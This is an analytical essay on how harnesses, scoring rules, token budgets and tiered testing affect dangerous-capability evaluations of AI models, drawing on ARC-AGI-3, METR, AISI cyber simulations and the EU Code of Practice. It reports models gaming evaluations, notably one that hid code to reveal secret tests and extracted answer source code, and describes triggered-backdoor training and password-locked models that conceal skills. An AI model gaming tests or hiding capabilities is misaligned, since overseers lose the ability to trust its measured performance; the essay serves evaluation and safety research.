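Broken tasks lower every model's score. InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high school students, contains ten that nobody can solve, so the highest possible score is 90%. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) removed those ten. They also removed a command in their harness that let the model give up.

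A harness's failure can look like the model's. *$A^2E$* (2026) compared several harnesses running the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found widely different success rates. In one case the harness timed out and submitted an empty answer. An empty answer scores zero, as a wrong one does, so only someone who reads the logs can tell that the model never finished.

Small losses in performance can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine features of a set-up each preserve 90% of a model's performance, only 39% is left (0.9⁹). In a worked example with figures from published comparisons, they get about 12%. That figure is only illustrative, because it assumes that the losses are independent, and four of the comparisons changed the model as well as the set-up.

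Readers often can't check for such losses. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. People cite these papers as evidence of what AI can't do, though they are not dangerous-capability evaluations.

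### Why success proves more than failure

A model that finds a flag has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound on capability. A failure does not set an upper bound, because a better prompt, further training or a new harness might turn it into a success. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have reached the model's best performance.

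In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of flaw in the way programs handle memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The model could therefore exploit all of these flaws, so the first test had a sensitivity of about 5%. Each failure in that test had a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, so it was almost no evidence that the model lacked the skill.

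Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. This is true of a harness that nobody has checked. But a failure is stronger evidence if there is reason to think the set-up would have revealed the capability, and they accept a version of this for misuse by people. If evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of a model, and still fail, attackers will probably fail too. They think current evaluations fall well short of that standard.

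Even a success is limited evidence of a model's ability. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test should do about as well on other questions from the same source, but it could do better or worse in real attacks, which aren't drawn from that source. The score also may not reflect the skill the test is meant to measure, because some models raise their scores by cheating.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the discarded reasoning

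The clearest recent measurements of a harness's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. The benchmark doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but its harness lowered scores in a way that could affect any long task.

GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled its developer because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to limits on the model's memory. After each move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.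 Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long (compaction). On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in the next model.

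In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the scores at each setting of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

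| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better in the second harness with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, where it scored 62.7%. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness might have believed that this score was close to the model's limit. The better runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

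ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. It treats the other harness as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's earlier coverage mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's figure on that harness is 62.7%.

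For a safety decision, the higher score matters more because someone planning harm has no reason to use the weaker harness. They wouldn't need special skill to use the stronger set-up, since OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The official harness therefore gave GPT-5.6 Sol less help than it had in the products ordinary customers were using.

### Three answers from one METR evaluation

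Scoring can matter as much as the harness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

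METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and none of these is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can hide a capability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting values a robust measurement, and it adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect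 how often a model cheats.

How to score a model that breaks into the scoring system also depends on the threat model. In a test of how well the model writes software, the break-in is a failure to do the task, but in a test of whether it can hack, the break-in demonstrates the skill being tested, and scoring it zero discards evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so this problem is unlikely to stay confined to one model.

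METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be good evidence, but the time-horizon test contributed little to these judgements.

### Other measured gains and losses

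Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with very little money. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, and allowed themselves eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They tried five kinds of improvement:

- giving the agent more attempts
- allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
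- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the harness's workflow

None of these used outside knowledge or a stronger model. On the 36 InterCode tasks set aside for testing, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the starting agent. Capture-the-flag tasks suit this approach because the agent can immediately check whether it has found the flag, which provides the examples it needs for training.

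Wei and colleagues also checked which of these improvements earlier evaluations had tried. OpenAI's published tests of o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed repeated attempts but tried none of the other four improvements. The test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government institutes also varied the number of rounds. None of the three evaluations refined the prompts or workflow step by step or trained the model on its own successes, although an attacker with an openly available model could do both.

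Changing the harness doesn't always raise a model's success rate. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran five families of models on the same 570 cases, once in Inspect, a general evaluation framework, and once in a harness associated with the model's own family. DeepSeek's success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher in its own harness, while GLM's was 6.8 points lower. Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference.

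Two harnesses can also produce similar totals but different results on individual cases. Counting a success as at least two good attempts out of three, Qwen succeeded on 75 cases in its own harness but not in Inspect, and on 59 in Inspect but not in its own harness. The totals differ by 16 cases, but the results differ on 134. Some of that difference is chance, since three attempts are few. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, rather than its average performance, has good reason to try more than one harness.

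The same prompt can help one model and hurt another. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) tested the common belief that strict, detailed instructions help weak models most and strong models least. Its strictest instructions hurt a leading chat model but helped a leading reasoning model more than any other model in the study. The study ran each of six models once on each of 24 tasks under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 432 runs. Each model's score under each set of instructions therefore rests on only 24 runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

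### No equivalent of the self-heating theory

The harness plays much the same role in an AI evaluation as test geometry does in a physical test. A 100 mm cube of charcoal may not catch fire at a temperature that would ignite a container-load. Similarly, a model can fail at a game it would finish if the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

A laboratory can use Frank-Kamenetskii's theory to calculate how hot the oven must be to make up for a small sample, and the theory let Dahlbom and colleagues work out why UN Test N.4 had passed a dangerous biocoal. Nobody has a similar formula for converting an AI model's score in a weak harness into its score in a strong one. The UK's AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. That is a large effect, but an evaluator can't use the range to work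 out how much a new model would gain.

Evaluators can't assume that a model performs best in its own family's harness. GLM did worse in its own, so a failure there doesn't show that a model would fail in every other harness. Arconic made a similar assumption about riveted panels, which also proved wrong.

According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. If a new model scores below an older, harmless one, an evaluator therefore can't conclude that the new model is harmless unless the ranking holds in other harnesses too.

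People keep improving harnesses after a model's release, whereas a cladding panel stays the same after its test. Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat their evaluations as methods advance. This works while the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still restrict it. Once the model's weights (the numbers that define it) are public, the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test reveals a danger.

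AI evaluators have an advantage over De Havilland, which had only one section of cabin and changed how it later behaved by testing its strength. Evaluators can run an unaltered copy of a model in as many harnesses as they can afford, so they can directly measure how the harness affects the result, even though they can't calculate it.

Without a theory, some researchers want evaluators to disclose the harness, and others want them to hold it constant. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes publishing a "Harness Card" with every result, and suggests that benchmarks either lock the harness or report how much scores vary between harnesses. It concedes that disclosure may not stop people from choosing a harness to get the result they want. A developer who wants a model to score below a danger threshold could pick a weak harness and describe it honestly.

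*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would fix the harness, the computing budget and the number of trials in advance. It proposes extra safeguards for any model that completes every step of a simulated cyberattack, known as TLO, often enough that the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. This requirement is meant to avoid depending on one lucky run, but with the specified Clopper–Pearson interval, any success meets it. One success in ten trials gives a lower limit of about 0.25%, so a single successful run would still trigger the rule. Fixing the harness makes results comparable between models, but the tests will keep missing whatever that harness misses.

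### How strong should elicitation be?

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the AI Security Institute wrote because methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. The checklist is meant to promote scientific rigour, knowledge sharing within the institute, and what the institute calls craftsmanship.

The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft. For rigour, researchers set a baseline, choose their type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study. They also keep test material out of the data they use to improve the model, and report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The craft covers finding and fixing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. The institute treats its advice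 on the more intuitive parts as provisional.

Testers still have to decide when to stop improving the set-up. One option is to stop once they can get at least as much out of the model as a real attacker could. Redwood Research calls this *human-bounding* elicitation, in which a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. It gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous than all the lone terrorists likely to try, and more skilled than most of them. Testers then compare their labour and skill with the attackers', which is easier than estimating the model's absolute limit.

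The argument is weaker when the attackers are more capable. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a state, whose abilities are largely secret. Evaluators can compensate by using versions of the model that attackers can't get, such as a version without safety training, but they lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

It also doesn't cover harm that a model might do by itself. Redwood Research uses *generalization-bounding* elicitation for the separate problem of a model that performs better in use than in the test because something in the new situation brings out the ability. Human skill then doesn't show how well the model could perform. AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to copy the experts could make it perform worse than it would with its own best strategy.

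### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has made the attacker standard a written requirement. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can accurately measure their full range. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed it.

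The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the detailed rules online in *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. It must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and also match how people are likely to use the model, including the harness and tools.

Other rules deal with the practical causes of low scores. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat runs. They need time to find and correct faults, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also need engineers who can look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. The Code lists adequate statistical power and repeated runs with different prompts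 and environments as signs of a sound evaluation.

The Code's elicitation rules don't apply to the lighter checks that developers carry out throughout a model's life, although the results of these checks help decide whether a fuller assessment is needed. A light check with too little elicitation could therefore delay a fuller assessment, at least until the one that the Code always requires before release. The Code also doesn't set a figure for how much elicitation is enough. Its "state of the art" standard depends on what other evaluators are doing, which may still be too little.

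Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the developers of these models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers, including demanding access to a model for evaluation and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Commission uses that access to test a model with a better harness, it could discover that the developer's elicitation was weak without an accident revealing it.

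Published reports alone would rarely reveal that an evaluation's set-up had hidden a capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods, though OpenAI didn't specify which evaluations had used its specially trained versions. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were marked "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done elicitation work without describing it, but readers have no way to judge their negative results. The comparison dates from November 2025, before enforcement began.

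### When elicitation overstates the danger

Strong elicitation can also produce a score that real users would never reach. One reason is that the set-up may contribute to the score. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own programs, and Astra built maze solvers and planning tools for individual games. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They are fair evidence of what people with the same tools could achieve, but poor evidence for everyone else.

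Evaluations can also be easier than real conditions, because a test environment usually resets after each failure and the agent can start again from the same position. Wei and colleagues point out that a real login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a real network may block the intruder. An attacker may then get only one try, so a success rate that depends on many tries would be misleading.

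Training a model to reveal a skill can instead create that skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success after such training is little evidence of what the model could do before.

Heavy elicitation through training can produce high scores in models that started without the capability, which affects positive results more than negative ones. Suppose that light elicitation reveals a capability in 60% of the models that have it and never in models that lack it. A low score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Suppose heavy elicitation reveals the capability in 95% of the models that have it, but also produces a high score in half the models that started without it. The ratio for a low score falls to 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. With a prior of 20%, a low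 score leaves a 9% chance of the capability after light elicitation and 2.4% after heavy elicitation. A high score is conclusive after light elicitation, but after heavy elicitation it raises the chance only to 32%. Heavy elicitation therefore suits evaluators who want to rule a capability out, unless it is so heavy that nearly every model passes. If 90% of the models without the capability scored high after training, the ratio for a low score would rise to 0.5, which is worse than with light elicitation.

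When an evaluation overstates a risk, developers and users may face delays and restrictions for a danger that few people could bring about. Evaluators can limit this by reporting several results instead of one. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, expertise and computing power. A report could give one score for a beginner with the public product and another for a skilled team that can retrain the model. If only the second score crosses the threshold, the developer has a reason to guard the weights closely but less reason to restrict the product.

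Such estimates still rely on evaluators imitating other people. Trials with real users avoid this, but they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how well the users draw out the model's capabilities as well as on the model itself. The results can also be inconclusive, as they were in Hong and colleagues' trial with laboratory beginners.

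## Budgets and early stopping in AI evaluations

Even in a good harness, a model can fail because its budget runs out before it finishes. Evaluators limit both each attempt and the evaluation as a whole. Either limit can hide a capability, much as a 24-hour battery test would miss a fire that takes 30 hours to start.

### What ends an attempt, and what ends the evaluation

Evaluators usually cap an attempt by time, money, steps or tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The caps keep tests affordable and comparable, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used to have little effect on results, because models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added expense. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that this had changed in cyber tests since November 2025, and that recent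 models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

The model can also end the attempt itself, by refusing the task or submitting an answer. On one benchmark that allowed ten hours, agents apparently stopped well before the limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr thinks the scores probably understate what the agents could do.

One remedy is to let the model try again within the same attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and prompted the model after each one to improve its answer or try something different. Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks where its effect was measured. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it added 9 percentage points when the model got no feedback and 25 when the model learned whether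 each answer was right. Someone trying to break into a computer usually learns whether an attempt worked, so a test without feedback may be harder than the real task.

An evaluation may end after a fixed number of attempts, when the release date arrives, or when the model scores low on a quick first test. Evaluators can run many copies of a model at once, so a deadline may not reduce the number of attempts much. It is more likely to leave too little time to read logs and fix the test harness.

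### At least one success in k attempts

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

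If a model can do a task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes 82% of the time, while an attacker who can make 200 will almost certainly see at least one.

The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model's average success rate on 100 tasks is 2%. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it should solve about 98 of them when given 200 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and can't solve the rest, it will still solve only two with 200 attempts at each.

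Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems, but they solved eight. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs of various models on a larger set of problems. Together, those runs had solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch AI expected the ceiling for the models of that time to be below 70%.

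### Two solutions or five

The formula also assumes that each attempt is long enough to succeed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes in unusual detail what happens when attempts are too short. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. These problems aren't dangerous, but the same budget effects could occur in a test of a dangerous skill.

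Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which brought its total to five solved problems.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
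| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300. Two of these problems were solved in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt at either could easily have failed even with a larger budget.

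An accident in the original run shows how the cap affects the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts that reached the supposed $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. One attempt solved problem 1 but cost $405, so they removed it from the score. Under the budget it actually had, Astra would have scored three instead of two.

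The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could check its remaining budget during an attempt. After Astra had spent $300, the harness showed about $140 still available, and Astra might have worked differently if it had known the true amount. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, recommends telling both people and AI agents their budget, since anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's. For the same reason, the first hour of a long attempt may not show what a model would do with only an hour.

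Astra's failures are weaker evidence than they look. Epoch AI made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. By the rule of three, Astra's average success rate across those attempts was probably below 1.7%. But most of these problems had only two to five attempts each. With 95% confidence, three failures at one problem rule out only success rates above 63%.

### A simulated attack on a company network

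The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

If the true success rate was 30%, three attempts would all have failed 34% of the time (0.7³). But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and across that range the chance of three failures in a row falls from 81% to 4%.

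Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, reports that no model had completed the simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens. Splitting the budget into ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore have produced no completions. For short tasks, several attempts may be a better use of the same budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that lengthening one attempt and adding parallel attempts improve results in different ways, so evaluators can't treat them as interchangeable.

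The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A completed attempt shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### How scores rise with the token budget

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On longer simulated attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no levelling off.

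Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. AISI found that an agent used thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' time horizon, here the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, because in May 2026 the longest task in the suite took 12 hours.

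McFadyen and colleagues checked whether scores had levelled off on seven benchmarks. They counted a curve as level if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is less than 0.3 points over the final doubling.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
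| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Yes, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No, for any of six models |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for older models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
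| AISI's short cyber tasks | not given | 50 million | not given | No, for any of ten models |
| The Last Ones | not given | 100 million | not given | For two of five models |

The FrontierMath gain rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

On The Last Ones, the two models that levelled off were the oldest and the newest. The oldest seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps. In April, AISI had found an earlier version still improving at 100 million tokens. The later version completed the simulation more often, and an attempt that has finished all 32 steps can't improve, which may explain part of the difference.

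A larger budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one unnamed model gained almost nothing from many more tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on the same benchmark rose with the budget, though unevenly. In that study's test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker runs. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

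A flat curve can also come from the test set-up. If the harness stops every attempt after 100 steps, raising the token limit beyond what 100 steps can use will change nothing, and the score will look like the best the model can do.

### When a cheap test decides whether to run the full one

Strong elicitation and large budgets are expensive, so evaluators may use *tiered testing*, in which they run a cheap test first and the full one only if the cheap one can't rule the capability out. This saves money on clearly incapable models, but evaluators can now miss a capable model at either stage.

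AISI illustrates the effect of budgets with a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Five attempts would produce at least one success 23% of the time at the lower budget and 83% of the time at the higher one. If evaluators run the higher-budget test only after a success at the lower budget, and the two results are independent, the chance of a success in both tests is 0.23 × 0.83, or about 19%. Even a perfect higher-budget test would raise this only to 23%.

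The solution is to run the full test in response to weaker signs, such as a model completing half the steps of a simulated attack. A false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary full test. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have the capability, and the full test detects it 95% of the time with no false alarms. A strict trigger sends 60% of the capable models and none of the others to the full test, while a loose trigger sends 98% of the capable models and half of the others.

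| Plan | Full tests per 100 models | Capable models missed, out of 20 | Chance that a cleared model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 100 | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| Strict trigger | 12 | 8.6 | 9.7% |
| Loose trigger | 60 | 1.4 | 1.7% |

The loose trigger avoids 40% of the full tests and misses few more models than running the full test on every model. This advantage depends on the 98% figure continuing to hold. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a low-budget trigger that worked on last year's models may miss more of this year's. Evaluators can check whether the figure still holds by occasionally running the full test on a model that the low-budget test has cleared.

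The lighter checks that the EU's Code of Practice allows between full assessments are a form of tiered testing. Outsiders may struggle to judge whether a developer's own trigger for a full assessment is loose enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of 12 developers and found that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Nobody can tell whether a preliminary score is safely below a danger threshold that isn't precisely defined.

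### Why a negative result expires

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking the industrial ones. The result was out of date within weeks, although no new model had been announced. By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

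The Erdős results also went out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

A negative result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Someone may build a better harness, or falling prices may let users buy more tokens for the same money. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of AISI's six longest cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt without the cap.

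Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how testing lags behind capability. They place dangers on a single scale of severity. A model can really reach level y_t, which tends to rise over time, and the evaluators' estimate ŷ is the highest level at which any test has detected it. Tests above y_t always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level u, and the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

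F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If r is the same at every level, the chance of detecting that a model has passed a danger threshold y* is 1 − exp(−r(y_t − y*)).

| Levels past the threshold | Chance of detection, r = 1 | Chance of detection, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 22% |
| 3 | 95% | 53% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 95% |

At the moment a model crosses the threshold, the chance of noticing is zero. Well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is 1/r levels too low on average, so more sensitive tests shorten the delay but don't remove it. If the tests stop at some level, r is zero above it, and the estimate stays at that level however capable the model becomes. AISI's short cyber tasks are close to this limit, because the latest models complete nearly all of the longest ones.

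A token cap has a similar effect because it lowers r most for long tasks, where the more serious capabilities would often show. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, so that the delay can't grow without limit. They say testing falls behind partly because of competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress. The single scale is the model's weakest assumption, because an AI system can be far better at one dangerous skill than at another.

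### The case for limits

At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is cheap for one attempt, but it adds up over many tasks and repeats. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so the last few percentage points cost the most. The benchmark run on the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000. Extra work brought the total to over $220,000 and yielded three more solutions.

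A low cap can also be useful. AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit when it tracks cyber progress, because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. It states that the limit understates what the models can do. METR considers a score at one fixed budget adequate when the score has levelled off by that point.

Irregular proposes judging budgets by *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most efficient, but it is the wrong place to stop if the aim is to rule out a capability, because an attacker who expects to gain a million dollars from one success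 can afford a higher cost per success.

A better limit for that purpose is the most a realistic attacker could spend. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, and the target doesn't lock the attacker out, 200 attempts cost $2,000 and have a 98% chance of at least one success. A criminal gang could easily afford that, so ten failed attempts in a laboratory should not reassure anyone. If a success would cost $10 million, only a state or a very rich group could afford one, and a developer might reasonably treat that as a different risk. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at both low and high budgets to show what poorly funded and well-funded misusers could do.

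A limit based on an attacker's spending has to allow for falling prices. If the price of a token halves every year and a model will be in use for two years, an attacker with $2,000 will be able to buy four times as many tokens by the end of that time as today. Evaluators who want their result to remain valid for the full two years should test with the larger number now.

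## Checking AI evaluations with models known to have the capability

A good harness and a large budget make an evaluation more likely to reveal a capability, but evaluators still can't tell how likely. To estimate that, they need a model that certainly has the capability but doesn't normally show it, which serves the same purpose as a planted crack or a dose of moxifloxacin. Researchers train models to hide a harmless skill, such as solving mathematics problems, and then see how much of it other methods can recover.

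### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models that do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. The researchers use the password to measure what the model can really do. They then try to reach the same score without it. A convenient measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that they recover:

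(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% while locked and 70% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 60% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further, in this case on correct answers from another source.

| Task | Good demonstrations needed | Performance recovered |
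|---|---|---|
| Writing code | often one | nearly all |
| Mathematics | often one | nearly all |
| Multiple-choice questions | a few hundred | nearly all |
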